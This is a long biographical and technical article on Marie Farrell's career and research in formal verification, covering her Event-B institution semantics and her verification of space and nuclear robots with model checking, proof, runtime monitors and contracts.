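# Marie Farrell: career and research in formal verification, from Maynooth to Manchester

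## Farrell's career, her collaborators and the methods she uses

Marie Farrell is a computer scientist at the University of Manchester. She works on formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying, building and checking software and systems. She applies them mostly to autonomous robots, which choose their own actions and often work in places too dangerous for people. Formal methods aim to establish what is true of every behaviour that a mathematical description of a program allows, whereas a test shows only how the program behaved when it was run. Engineers have good reason to want both kinds of evidence for a robot in orbit, because nobody can go and switch it off by hand.

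### From Maynooth to Manchester

Farrell studied at Maynooth University in Ireland from 2009 to 2013 and took a first-class degree in computer science and applied mathematics. According to her website, she spent six weeks in 2012 on funded research into Event-B, a language that describes a system by its variables, the invariants they must satisfy and the events that change them. That year she was also the only undergraduate at VerifyThis, a contest in which teams have a fixed time to write programs and prove them correct. For her final-year project, under Rosemary Monahan, she tried to make the proofs produced by Event-B's software tools readable to engineers with no training in logic.

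She began a doctorate at Maynooth in October 2013 on a four-year Irish government scholarship. Monahan and James F. Power supervised her. In her 2017 thesis, she gave Event-B a mathematical foundation using the theory of institutions, a general way of describing logics.

From 2018 to 2020 she was a research associate, first at the University of Liverpool and then at Manchester. During this period, three British robotics "hubs" ran as large research programmes with funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The University of Liverpool's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Group* lists them as the Future AI and Robotics Hub for Space (FAIR-SPACE, 2017–2020), Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN, 2017–2021), and a hub for offshore energy installations (ORCA, 2017–2021). On her old Liverpool page, Farrell wrote that she worked "primarily" on FAIR-SPACE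 and also participated in the other two.

In 2020 she returned to Maynooth as a senior postdoctoral researcher on VALU3S, a European Union project on the safety and security of automated systems, where she worked on the requirements for an aircraft engine controller. She went back to Manchester in 2022 on a Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship that runs until 2027. Her title there is Royal Academy of Engineering Research Fellow (Lecturer), and there is no sign that it changed in 2026. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) acknowledges the fellowship. She was still publishing from Manchester in November 2026, when *Plenty to FRET About*, which she wrote with Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, formalised the safety requirements of a robot that helps people to dress.

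### The Liverpool and Manchester verification groups

Four people from 2018–2020 appear throughout her later work. Michael Fisher, Clare Dixon and Louise Dennis were Liverpool's investigators on both FAIR-SPACE and RAIN, and Fisher was also its investigator on ORCA. Matt Luckcuck, like Farrell, was a research associate.

Fisher took his doctorate at Manchester in 1987, with a thesis on temporal logics, which express order in time using terms such as "always" and "eventually". He holds a Royal Academy of Engineering chair at Manchester for 2019–2029 and spends 40% of his time on secondment to the British government as an adviser on robotics. He studies the decisions robots make and their reasons for them. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Chair in Emerging Technologies 2019*, his aim is to prove mathematically that a robot's choices are always the safest and "most ethical" ones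 open to it. This is an ambitious aim, because someone must first define "most ethical" precisely enough for a proof. According to *Marie Farrell*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, she and Fisher published together from 2018 to 2024.

Dennis was a researcher on Fisher's earlier Verifiable Autonomy project at Liverpool and now leads the Manchester group. She works on agent programs, which choose their actions by reasoning about explicit beliefs and goals, and on how to verify them and give them ethical rules. In 2019 she, Webster and others wrote about a "Why did you do that?" button for robot users. Her papers with Farrell run from a survey of robot verification, which first appeared in 2018, to a 2025 study of what a nuclear robot should be able to explain.

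Dixon works on theorem proving for temporal and modal logics and on the verification of robots. She was a professor at Liverpool until June 2020, when she moved to Manchester. She and Farrell published together between 2018 and 2024, mostly on space robots and on the security of messages between vehicles.

Luckcuck's career has overlapped most with Farrell's. According to the University of Nottingham, where he is now an assistant professor, he worked on RAIN at Liverpool and then at Manchester, followed by VALU3S at Maynooth. So the two worked together on both projects and at all three universities. He specialises in specifying how safety-critical software should behave, and in model checking, requirements and runtime verification. He and Farrell have published together every year from 2018 to 2026.

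The Liverpool and Manchester groups consist largely of the same people at different times. The Autonomy and Verification Network began as a laboratory at Liverpool. When its members left for other universities, they turned it into a network, led by Fisher, so they could keep working together. It now has members at Manchester, Nottingham, Aberdeen and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, among others. Dennis, Dixon and Fisher (2022) describe the current Manchester group as having a long history at both universities. Farrell also moved from Liverpool to Manchester, partway through a research contract.

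### Specifying and checking a small robot

In *Strong Software Reliability for Autonomous Space Robotics*, a talk about her fellowship, Farrell (2023) imagined a village on the Moon with a single rule: robots should always maintain a safe distance from astronauts. No tool can check this rule as written, because it doesn't specify the distance or whether the robot is at fault when an astronaut walks up to it. A formal specification describes, in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, what a system must do. Engineers have to settle such points to write one.

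Suppose they settle on two metres. To keep the example small, the robot and one astronaut face each other on a straight track, *d* whole metres apart. The specification in temporal logic is G(*d* ≥ 2), where G means "at every moment from now on". Each second, the robot and the astronaut can each advance one metre, back away one metre, or wait. The first version of the robot's program advances if *d* is at least 3 and otherwise waits.

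Model checking automatically explores the states that a model can reach to see whether a property always holds. Here the checker soon finds a failure in which the robot advances at *d* = 3, the astronaut steps forward in the same second, and the gap shrinks to 1. The tool reports these steps as a counterexample, which makes the method very attractive in practice because the engineer can see what went wrong. Raising the advance threshold to 4 removes that failure but leaves another, in which the robot waits at *d* = 2 while the astronaut walks up to it. A third version advances when *d* is at least 4, waits at 3 and backs away at 2. The checker finds no violation in this version if the gap starts at two metres or more.

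Model checking has then shown that no state of this model breaks the rule, for a track of some fixed length. The exploration needs a finite model, or a finite summary of an infinite one, and the number of states grows very fast. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. Engineers therefore tend to model only part of the robot. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe one such case, in which researchers used model checking on the decision-making rules of a robot butler in a house at the University of Hertfordshire.

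Theorem proving establishes the property by logical argument, with a computer checking or finding the steps. For the third program it is enough to show that if *d* ≥ 2 now, then *d* ≥ 2 one second later:

- If *d* ≥ 4, the robot and the astronaut together close the gap by at most 2, which leaves at least 2.
- If *d* = 3, the robot waits and the astronaut closes the gap by at most 1, which leaves at least 2.
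- If *d* = 2, the robot adds 1 and the astronaut takes away at most 1, which again leaves at least 2.

By induction, the rule always holds, for a track of any length. Such proofs take labour and skill. Somebody usually has to find the right statement to prove, and when an attempt gets stuck, the program may be wrong or the prover may just need another hint.

Both results concern the model and rest on the assumptions that the robot has room behind it, that its sensor reads the gap correctly and that no astronaut covers more than a metre in a second. If an astronaut runs, the robot may be too close even though the proof is still valid.

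Runtime verification deals with some of this by checking the system against its specification while it runs. In the example, a monitor reads the measured gap every second and raises an alarm when it falls below 2. The monitor needs no theory of how astronauts walk. It can also check the assumptions behind the proof. If the gap shrinks by three metres in one second, the operators know that the model no longer fits. But a monitor checks only the current run, it depends on the same sensor as the robot, and an alarm at *d* = 1 comes after the robot has broken the rule. It also cannot show that a requirement like "the robot eventually reaches the airlock" has been violated, because the robot might still arrive. Fisher (2021), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, warned an audience of roboticists that runtime verification "is not (always) the answer".

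None of the three can show whether two metres was the right distance to specify. A robot that constantly backs away from people would still satisfy the specification.

### The fellowship

The fellowship, "Strong Software Reliability for Autonomous Space Robotics", starts from these limits. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Research Fellowships 2022* argues that distance and delayed communication force robots in space to act independently, and that engineers, governments and companies will have little confidence in them without a fundamental change in how people verify and assess them. Farrell aims to find new ways of "describing, analysing, and assuring" what the robots do, with a separate strand of research for each.

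Requirements specification comes first. In a 2023 talk, Farrell framed it as the question "What should I verify?" and said that requirements engineering for autonomous systems, including machine learning, is very difficult. For example, one requirement in the talk was that the error of a neural network estimating how far a rover has strayed from the centre line of a taxiway "must not exceed X". Somebody still has to choose X and decide what counts as the true distance when measuring the error.

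The second strand, heterogeneous verification, means using different verification methods on one system, each where it fits best. For the small robot, that means a proof for the decision rule and a monitor for the sensor and the astronaut. Real robots are more varied. Farrell and colleagues observe that software that decides by explicit rules is often easier to inspect and verify, that software that has learned from data usually scales better, and that one machine may contain both. *Safe-ROS* (2025), an architecture for robots in safety-critical settings, is a recent example, verified using both model checking and an automatic correctness proof. Farrell's own case studies on space and nuclear robots are the main evidence for the approach.

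The third strand is system assurance, the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system, for example to a regulator. It is probably the hardest of the three to finish, because separate results do not make a case for the whole robot until somebody has argued that they fit together. Farrell told an audience in 2023 that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unsolved", and she and her colleagues described it as "unresolved" in a workshop report published in June 2026, four years into the fellowship.

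### Workshops, conferences and the P7009 standard

Farrell also co-chaired the Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS), which Luckcuck co-founded, from its first year, 2019, until 2023. FMAS's *Eighth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists challenges including changing environments, the verification of robots' decisions, and the use of formal results as evidence for certifiers. She was general chair of the International Conference on Integrated Formal Methods (iFM) in 2024 and chaired its programme committee in 2025. The conference suits her work because it is about combining methods.

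In June 2024, Farrell and three colleagues organised a week-long meeting in the Netherlands, with 30 participants, to bring together the FMAS community and a neighbouring one that builds robots and software agents. The organisers saw complementary gaps in the two communities: FMAS often lacked detailed, industrial-scale problems, and the other community tended not to know what formal methods could do for it.

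Her work on standards is closer to the regulator. She is secretary of the working group behind P7009, a project of the international engineering body IEEE on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe system does no unacceptable harm when something in it breaks. In *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), Farrell, Luckcuck, Fisher and others gave the reasons for such a standard: parts wear out, surroundings change unpredictably, and a robot's internal picture of its environment may be inadequate. The running astronaut is an example of the last problem, in which a failure arises although every component works as its designers intended.

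The standard sets requirements for designing fail-safe mechanisms. According to StandICT.eu, a catalogue of standards, it covers how to test and certify how safely a system fails, with grades that run from weak to strong. If a system gets a poor grade, its developers can follow the standard's guidance on how to improve it. Developers, users and regulators can all use it.

The IEEE authorised the P7009 project in June 2017. Wallace, who chairs the working group, writes in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* that the ballot ran from November 2023 to March 2024. The IEEE (2024) approved the text on 20 May and published it on 5 July as IEEE 7009-2024, an active standard that is free to read. In November 2024 it authorised the same group to write a companion, P7009.1, on how to intervene when an autonomous system in service starts behaving anomalously.

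## The doctoral work: a mathematical foundation for Event-B

Engineers use Event-B to prove that a specification is safe before anyone writes the program. They have applied it to air-traffic control, train interlocking and medical devices. Its software, the Rodin platform, works out which statements about the specification need proof and proves as many as it can automatically. In her doctoral thesis, *Event-B in the Institutional Framework*, Farrell (2017) set out to give the Event-B language an exact mathematical meaning.

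### A pair of traffic lights

Her running example is a crossing with one light for cars and one for pedestrians. An Event-B "machine" describes it with two variables, `cars_go` and `peds_go`, each true or false. The important invariant, a condition that must hold in every state, is

¬(`peds_go` = true ∧ `cars_go` = true)

so the two lights never both show "go". Both variables start as false, and four events can then change them. An event has an action, which is the change it makes, and may have a guard, which is the condition under which it can happen. The event `set_peds_go` has the guard `cars_go` = false and the action `peds_go` := true. The event `set_cars_go` is its mirror image. Two "stop" events set a variable to false and need no guard. When several events are possible, any of them may happen next.

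Rodin requires a proof that each event preserves the invariant. The guard of `set_peds_go` ensures that `cars_go` is false when the event happens, and the action makes `peds_go` true without changing `cars_go`. Only one light shows "go" afterwards, so the invariant still holds. Without the guard, the event could also happen when `cars_go` is true and `peds_go` is false. That state satisfies the invariant, but the event would leave both variables true. The proof would fail, and the engineer could see which case broke it.

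Refinement adds detail to a specification while proving that the detailed version still satisfies the original. In Farrell's second machine, the lights are red or green, and pedestrians have a button. Two "gluing invariants" link the machines. One states that `peds_go` is true exactly when `peds_colour` is green, and the other states the same for cars. The event `set_peds_green` refines `set_peds_go`, and its guard requires that the cars' light is red and that somebody has pushed the button.

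*Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (2015), which applies Event-B to an aircraft software standard, describes two of the proofs that a refinement needs. Guard strengthening means that whenever the detailed event can happen, the abstract one can too. In this example, a red light for cars implies `cars_go` = false, and the button only makes the guard stricter. Simulation means that the detailed action doesn't contradict the abstract one, and turning the pedestrians' light green matches setting `peds_go` to true. Once these proofs are done, there is no need for a new proof that the lights are never both green, because `cars_go` and `peds_go` would both have to be true, which the first machine rules out.

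### What Event-B lacked

Farrell found three defects in the language. The most fundamental was that Event-B had no formal semantics, or exact account of what all its constructs mean. *Rewriting and Well-Definedness within a Proof System* (2010) gives the usual view, that a model gets its meaning from its proof obligations, the statements Rodin generates for people to prove. Farrell grants that this approach is flexible, and it is enough for someone who only wants to prove a model safe. But a list of things to prove is hard to compare with a diagram or a Java program. Other researchers had used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to give a semantics to Event-B's underlying logic, but not to the full modelling language.

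Event-B also had no standard way to build a specification from modules. The traffic-light example shows the problem, since `set_cars_go` and `set_peds_go` are the same event written twice with the names swapped. The B method, the older language from which Event-B developed, had keywords for reusing one machine inside another, but Event-B dropped them. Farrell lists nine Rodin plug-ins that offer modular features of some kind, but it was unclear whether an engineer could combine work done with different plug-ins.

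Finally, the links to other languages were ad hoc. She lists another twelve plug-ins for these links, and three of them produce quite different Java programs from an Event-B model: one runs several threads, one works through a series of if-else statements, and one keeps its data in a database. Proving that such programs agree would require a formal semantics for the part of Java they use, and Event-B had no formal semantics either.

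### Institutions

Farrell's remedy for all three was the theory of institutions, which Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall introduced in the 1970s. An institution describes a logic in four parts:

- **Signatures** are vocabularies, such as the names of variables and events.
- **Sentences** are the statements that one can write with a given vocabulary.
- **Models** are the mathematical structures that the sentences describe.
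- **Satisfaction** is the relation that holds between a model and a sentence when the sentence is true of the model.

There are also maps between vocabularies, called signature morphisms, which can rename things or place a small vocabulary inside a larger one. Suppose σ maps a vocabulary Σ to a vocabulary Σ′. Then σ carries sentences forwards, from Σ to Σ′, and models backwards, from Σ′ to Σ. For every sentence φ over Σ and every model *M*′ over Σ′, an institution must meet the satisfaction condition:

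*M*′ ⊨ Sen(σ)(φ) ⇔ Mod(σ)(*M*′) ⊨ φ

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", Sen(σ)(φ) is the translated sentence, and Mod(σ)(*M*′) is the model cut down to the old vocabulary.

A vocabulary for a single traffic light has `i_go` for this light and `u_go` for the other one, and σ renames them to `cars_go` and `peds_go`. The sentence φ is that `i_go` and `u_go` are never both true. One way to check φ is to translate it and see whether the result is true of the whole crossing. The other is to look at only the parts of the crossing that the old names cover, which leaves out the button, and see whether φ itself is true. The satisfaction condition guarantees that both checks give the same answer. Goguen and Burstall's slogan for this was "Truth is invariant under change of notation". For an engineer, it means that renaming a component to fit it into a larger system cannot change what its sentences mean.

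### EVT, the institution for Event-B

Farrell called her institution EVT. Farrell, Monahan and Power published the first version in *An Institution for Event-B* (2017), and Farrell's thesis added a kind of sentence for invariants.

EVT rests on first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Its signatures add events and variables to the first-order vocabulary. An event becomes a name paired with a formula, in which a prime marks a variable's value afterwards:

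⟨`set_peds_go`, `cars_go` = false ∧ `peds_go`′ = true⟩

An invariant becomes a sentence that must hold before and after every event. A model supplies a set of starting states and, for each event other than the initial one, a set of before-and-after pairs of states. For `set_peds_go`, the largest possible set has two pairs. In one, both lights start at "stop" and the pedestrian light changes to "go". In the other, the pedestrian light is already at "go" and stays there.

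To test a sentence, one puts the values from each pair into the formula and evaluates the result in first-order logic. This let Farrell derive the satisfaction condition for EVT from the one known for first-order logic. She also defined a comorphism, a mapping between institutions that preserves truth, to embed first-order logic in EVT. She proved that two models that agree on their shared vocabulary can be merged, which modular specifications require.

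In Rodin, an invariant has to be proved, whereas EVT treats it as a condition on models and excludes any pair of states that breaks it. The faulty crossing, with its guard deleted, therefore still has models in EVT in which the dangerous step never happens, so engineers would still need Rodin's proofs to find the mistake.

Farrell's treatment of variables that an action doesn't mention is more questionable. The safety check on `set_peds_go` assumed that `cars_go` stays the same, which some languages guarantee with a "frame condition". Farrell left this condition out of the thesis definition because one specification might freeze a variable that another changes, and the two would then contradict each other when combined. She added that, "as far as we can tell", Event-B's informal semantics doesn't require one. But without it, the sentence ⟨`set_peds_stop`, `peds_go`′ = false⟩ allows the cars'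 light to change to "go" in the same step. That doesn't break the invariant, but an engineer would hardly take the event to mean that.

To translate complete specifications, Farrell divided Event-B into three layers:

| Layer | What it contains | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical language | Sets, constants, axioms | First-order logic |
| Infrastructure | Variables, invariants, variants, events | EVT sentences |
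| Superstructure | Links between components, such as "refines" and "sees" | Operations on whole specifications |

(A variant is a number that certain events must decrease, which helps to prove that they cannot go on for ever.)

She then wrote EB2EVT, a translator written in about 700 lines of Haskell code. It reads Rodin's files and produces EVT specifications in a notation close to that of Hets, the main software for working with institutions. She tested it on a textbook model of cars crossing a bridge, with three refinement steps.

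The translator was a prototype, and the thesis contains some mismatches. The formal definition of an event's formula uses "there exists" over the event's parameters, but the Haskell excerpt uses "for all". In the bridge example, the translation gives two events that must decrease the variant a weaker label, which only requires that they not increase it. Neither mismatch affects the definition of EVT, but either could change the meaning of a translated specification.

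### Combining specifications and translating diagrams

Once a language is an institution, it gains a set of operators that work on specifications in any institution. The operator `with` renames, `and` combines, `then` adds new material, and `hide via` restricts a specification to a smaller vocabulary. Farrell could now specify one traffic light and build the crossing from two renamed copies:

(`LightAbstract` with σ₁) and (`LightAbstract` with σ₂)

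For the coloured version, she wrote the button as a separate specification and attached it to the pedestrians' light, whereas in the original machine the button's details are scattered over six lines. Writing it separately requires some care with names. The operators merge events that share a name, so an accidental match would join two unrelated events.

In an appendix, Farrell used these operators to express what each modular plug-in does. The operators cover most of the plug-ins' features but cannot, for example, rename an event's parameters, because parameters aren't part of an EVT signature.

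Refinement also gets a compact definition. If SP_A is the abstract specification, SP_C the concrete one and σ the map from the abstract vocabulary to the concrete one, then SP_C refines SP_A when

Mod(σ)(SP_C) ⊆ Mod(SP_A)

Every behaviour of the detailed system, when described in the abstract vocabulary, must be one that the abstract specification allows. For example, if we describe the crossing with colours and a button using only "go" and "stop", its behaviour must follow the rules of the abstract crossing.

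To link Event-B to other languages, Farrell chose state machines in UML, a widely used family of software diagrams. Other researchers had already defined an institution for them, and she built a comorphism from it to EVT. Each arrow in the diagram becomes an event, and a new variable records the current state. In her cash-machine example, a customer who mistypes a PIN can try again if there have been fewer than three attempts. The resulting event requires the state to be "Verifying" and `trialsNum` to be less than 3. It then adds one to `trialsNum` and changes the state to "CardEntered".

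An existing plug-in, UML-B, already turned such diagrams into Event-B. Farrell ran its output through EB2EVT and found that it corresponded to the result of her comorphism, which she took as evidence that the plug-in has a sound basis. This evidence comes from one example, and the proof assumes a translation between the two underlying logics that she sketched but did not fully construct. The translation also drops the messages that a UML machine sends. She could not run the comorphism in Hets because Hets did not yet include the UML institution.

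### Copied text in 85 projects

An example with two traffic lights gives little reason to redesign a language, so Farrell also measured how much duplication real specifications contain. She collected 85 Event-B projects from public websites, conference case studies and individual developers. Together they had 468 machines, 359 contexts (the files that hold constants and data types) and 10,828 events. The smallest project had 29 sentences and the largest 26,395.

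Her Python programs searched for "clones", a term from research on copied program code. A type-1 clone is an exact copy apart from layout and comments. A type-2 clone matches once the variable names are made anonymous. In a type-3 clone only part of the text matches. She ignored anything with two sentences or fewer. The programs found these pairs:

| Component | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
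| Contexts | 18 | 0 | 22 |
| Machines | 13 | 7 | 937 |
| Events | 276 | 942 | 4,781 |

In one satellite project, an event with nine sentences and three parameters appeared three times, word for word. An engineer could use the operators to write it once and rename it.

The high totals for events need some discounting. A refined machine often repeats events from the machine it refines, so many pairs are by-products of refinement. Most of the type-3 matches between machines covered only a small share of the text. A single project, Midas, which specifies a processor's instruction set, supplied 2,500 of the events. The best evidence for Farrell's argument is probably the 210 cases, about 1.9% of all the events, in which an event was a clone of another in the same machine. Refinement between machines cannot explain these. The duplication is real, but it doesn't show that most Event-B users badly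 need new operators.

On average, Rodin automatically proved 91.1% of the proof obligations in the study's 69 smaller projects, but 78.6% in the 16 larger ones. Farrell acknowledged that the sample mixed textbook exercises with industrial systems and might have been too small to generalise from.

### After the thesis

Farrell, Monahan and Power developed the semantics into a full journal paper, *Building Specifications in the Event-B Institution* (2022), which uses the bridge as its worked example. Power died before the journal accepted it, and his co-authors dedicated it to him. Farrell's space-robotics project helped fund the later work, although the paper is about Event-B in general.

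In a short summary under the same title, Farrell, Monahan and Power (2023) offered the semantics as a template for anyone who wants to extend Event-B. They were still "actively exploring" how to write specifications that mix several languages, and they named robotics as a field that needs them. Six years after the thesis, most of the work on mixing languages, the part of its programme with the most obvious practical appeal, remained to be done. The evidence that EVT is useful came mainly from its own designers' demonstrations with the traffic lights, the bridge and the cash machine.

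Farrell noted that Hets cannot represent an institution's models or its satisfaction relation, so it cannot check that a proposed institution is one. She suggested using a theorem prover such as Coq. Conor Reynolds later formalised EVT in Coq, including its satisfaction condition and the embedding of first-order logic. He then worked with Farrell at Manchester in an EPSRC-funded post on the semantics of Event-B.

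His formalisation removes most of the worry about mistakes in long handwritten proofs, but it cannot settle whether EVT matches what Event-B's users mean. Even if Coq confirms that a definition without a frame condition forms a valid institution, somebody still has to decide whether the pedestrians' "stop" event should be able to change the cars' light.

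## Verifying space and nuclear robots with several methods

Farrell's doctorate was about combining specifications written in different languages. From 2018 she worked at Liverpool on a related problem in robotics, where a single robot may need several verification methods.

### The argument for combining methods

Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, set out the case that most of her later work on robots follows. Their argument has three premises:

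1. A robot combines unlike parts. It has hardware that moves through the physical world, software with deadlines to meet, and often software that makes decisions or adapts to its surroundings.
2. Engineers verify these parts in different ways. They can use model checking on a program that makes decisions, but they may have to test a vision component and analyse a learning component statistically.
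3. No single formal method suits all the parts. Proof copes with the large numbers of states that defeat model checking, but the authors thought that engineers could not apply it directly to program code.

They concluded that "only *integrated* formal methods will suffice" for robots. As evidence, they cited a comparison of four specification languages for robot swarms, none of which was sufficient alone. They also cited a project on convoys of driverless cars that used one tool for the cars' decisions, another for timing and a third method for spatial reasoning.

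These examples show that combining methods helps, but not that it is necessary. The premises also support using several methods without necessarily *integrating* them. The authors gave the further reason needed for integration later in the paper, where they argued that each layer of a robot relies on the layers below it, so somebody has to verify the interactions too. They called this "a huge challenge" and acknowledged that no general framework existed. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, also saw promise in the approach for robots, but listed threats to its adoption and called for empirical research alongside the theory.

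### Two rovers

NASA's Curiosity rover takes most of its orders from Earth, and a message needs between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, gave a simulated Curiosity its own decision-making program. It patrols a few waypoints and skips any with high radiation. The simulation uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. The team chose a method for each part:

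| Part | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making program | Model checking with AJPF, a tool for agent programs | After setting off for waypoint A, the rover eventually "believes" it is at A |
| Link between this program and its surroundings | Proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier | The rover does nothing until its wheels, arm and mast are ready |
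| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | Model checking in CSP, a language for communicating processes | A node that sends the arm a goal eventually gets a result |
| The running system | Runtime monitors | The wind and radiation readings fit the assumptions of the Dafny proof |

"Believes" here means that the program has recorded that the rover is at A. A rover with a faulty position sensor could therefore satisfy this property in the wrong place. No result in the table covers the whole journey from decision to arrival.

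In 2021, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues applied several methods to a NASA inspection rover, which had to avoid obstacles, keep its battery from running out and visit every reachable point of interest. They wrote the requirements in FRET, NASA's requirements tool, and checked a model of the rover with CoCoSpec, a contract language that works with a model checker. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) later explained in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* that CoCoSpec could not handle the route planner's requirements on grids larger than 4 × 4. The team therefore used Event-B to prove the properties for a grid of any size. This sacrificed some accuracy, because the proof was about a more abstract planner than the one in the original model. Still, of these studies, this one probably supports the 2018 argument most clearly, because Event-B could handle grids that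 CoCoSpec could not.

### From separate results to the whole robot

The main objection to verifying parts separately is that the results may not guarantee how the whole robot behaves. Even if every part of a rover passes its own check, the rover may fail because one node misreads another's message or because a decision rests on an old sensor reading. Using several methods makes the problem worse, since a proof and a test report are not written in a common language. Cardoso and colleagues did not link their Curiosity results, leaving that for future work.

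Luckcuck and colleagues reply to the objection with contracts. They began this work in 2018 and were still revising the paper in August 2026. Each node gets a contract in first-order logic that states what the node assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output:

Assume(input) ⇒ ◇ Guarantee(output)

The symbol ◇ means "eventually". Suppose node 1 sends its output to node 2, and node 1's guarantee implies node 2's assumption. Then the two contracts combine into one:

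Assume₁(input) ⇒ ◇ Guarantee₂(output)

Other rules cover loops and nodes with several inputs or outputs. Whoever verifies a node can use proof, model checking or testing to check it against its contract.

Their main example is a wheeled rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a simulated nuclear waste store. They reduced its software to four nodes, which estimate its position, drive it, read the radiation sensor and decide what to do next. The decision node assumes the radiation status is green, orange or red. The sensor node guarantees this, because it reports green for readings below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250. The contracts are therefore compatible, and the rules imply that the decision node's guarantee will eventually hold in the system if the rover has a unique position and the radiation reading isn't negative.

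This result is only as good as the evidence for each node, and some of the evidence is informal. The team reviewed the position node's code by eye. For the driving node, they ran 47 simulated trips to random places. On average the rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal, and they concluded that the node met its contract because they had set a tolerance of 25 cm. But the worst trip ended 43 cm away, which is outside the tolerance. (The standard deviation they give, 4 mm, can't be right either if the errors ranged from 8 to 43 cm.)

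The rules also leave work for the engineer. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so two inputs that each arrive eventually may not be available at the same moment. The rules therefore assume that a node's output persists once produced, and the engineer must ensure that it does. The team applies the rules by hand, and there is no formal link between a contract and the method that checks the node.

A contract can also misstate a requirement. The rover's first requirement counts only red as too much radiation, whereas the decision node's contract sends the rover back to the entrance on orange as well. That may be sensible caution, but the rules for combining contracts cannot detect that it differs from the requirement.

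As a safeguard, the team's tool, VANDA, automatically turns each contract's guarantees, but not its assumptions, into a runtime monitor. If something in the surroundings breaks an assumption and a guarantee then fails, the engineer sees the failure but may have to look for the cause.

Contracts are a good way to show how the separate results relate, but they are less good at providing a guarantee, because people still have to check the remaining conditions.

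### Grasping a spent rocket motor

Spent rocket stages and other launch products make up about 18% of catalogued space debris. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues verified the software for a robot arm that captures an old rocket motor by its nozzle. Mavrakis and Gao had already designed the grasping algorithm, and the system was almost complete. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) contrasts this with other case studies that used formal methods from the beginning.

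The team first modelled the system in AADL, a language for describing hardware and software architectures. The service vehicle has a camera, an arm and a gripper. The camera produces a "point cloud", a set of points in space that traces the surfaces in view. An image-processing component removes distant points, thins out the rest and filters out noise. A grasp-finding component then measures how smooth the nozzle is around each point, groups the points into patches, calculates a possible grasp for each patch and selects the best. Finally, a controller moves the arm. Image processing and grasp finding were originally one piece of code. The team split them while modelling the system, which made each easier to specify.

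They then wrote 20 requirements. Two apply to the whole system: the vehicle shall grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and it shall not collide with the target. The other 18 are more specific. For example, the point cloud shall not be empty, the gripper shall apply a force of 180 newtons, and the arm shall pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres.

The team translated all 20 requirements into FRET's restricted English, and the meaning of at least one changed. The grasp finder was originally required to generate "several candidate grasping points", but the formal version only requires the number of grasps to be at least zero, which even an empty list satisfies.

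Next came the proofs in Dafny. A Dafny method has preconditions, which must be true when it starts, and postconditions, which it must make true by the time it ends. For image processing, with `p` as the point cloud, the main ones are:

- requires 0 < `p.Length`
- ensures `filteredimage.Length` ≤ `p.Length`
- ensures `filteredimage.Length` > 0

If the original cloud has at least one point, the filtered cloud has at least one too and is no larger than the original. The filters use loops that may run any number of times. To prove something about a loop, the user supplies an invariant that holds before and after every pass, much as an Event-B invariant holds before and after every event. Dafny sends the resulting statements to an automatic prover, which proved all of them. The proofs covered five requirements, including that the chosen grasp is one of those calculated and that the program reports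 an error if none were calculated.

These proofs are about a Dafny model, but the robot runs Python. Dafny lacked the Python libraries that the software uses, so the team wrote simplified versions of the library functions. In their depth filter, they added a branch that returns the original cloud unfiltered when every point is too far away. This makes the postcondition true, but the grasp finder would then work with the points that the filter should have removed. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, unlike ordinary Python code.

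Many of the other requirements depend on the camera, arm and gripper, and here the team relied on runtime verification. They built monitors for eight requirements with a tool called ROSMonitoring, using the temporal logic that FRET had produced. One of the monitors checks that the gripper is near the best grasping point whenever it grasps:

■ (*grasp* ⇒ *near*)

The symbol ■ means "at every moment so far". During a run, the monitor can report a definite violation, but a "satisfied" result is provisional until the run ends.

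The two methods complement each other. For example, the Dafny proof assumes that the point cloud contains at least one point from the camera, and a monitor checks that it does. In these experiments, however, the monitors read log files afterwards, so they could not have stopped the arm.

The team neither proved nor monitored three of the requirements. They positioned the camera at the right distance themselves, kept the target still before contact, and watched to see that the arm followed its path.

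They tested the system in a weightless simulation and on a laboratory testbed with two industrial arms. One arm, on a two-metre track, represented the service vehicle. The other held the target and imitated how it would drift when pushed.

In simulation, the system met the requirements. On the hardware, the monitors reported two violations. A safety mode prevented the arm from pulling the target far enough, and the gripper could not always reach 180 newtons, which was its maximum force. The team then changed the requirements to a pull of 0.2–0.5 metres and a force of 100–180 newtons. (The paper's text gives the distances in centimetres, but its list of requirements has metres.)

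Changing the requirement after the robot failed it seems reasonable, because the original force left no margin and the simulation had not shown the problem. But the new lower limit came from experiments on the ground, and a real motor in orbit might need a firmer grip.

The team also injected one fault by reducing the gripping force to 40 newtons, and the target slipped out of the gripper during the pull. The monitors for force and pulling distance both detected the violation, about 134 seconds after the system first detected the grasp. This shows that the monitors work, but the test was easy because the force monitor measures the quantity that the team had changed.

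Farrell and colleagues concluded that the more modular a system is, the easier it is to verify. Their own system was moderately complex, and they were free to reorganise its code. A team verifying another company's finished product may not have that freedom.

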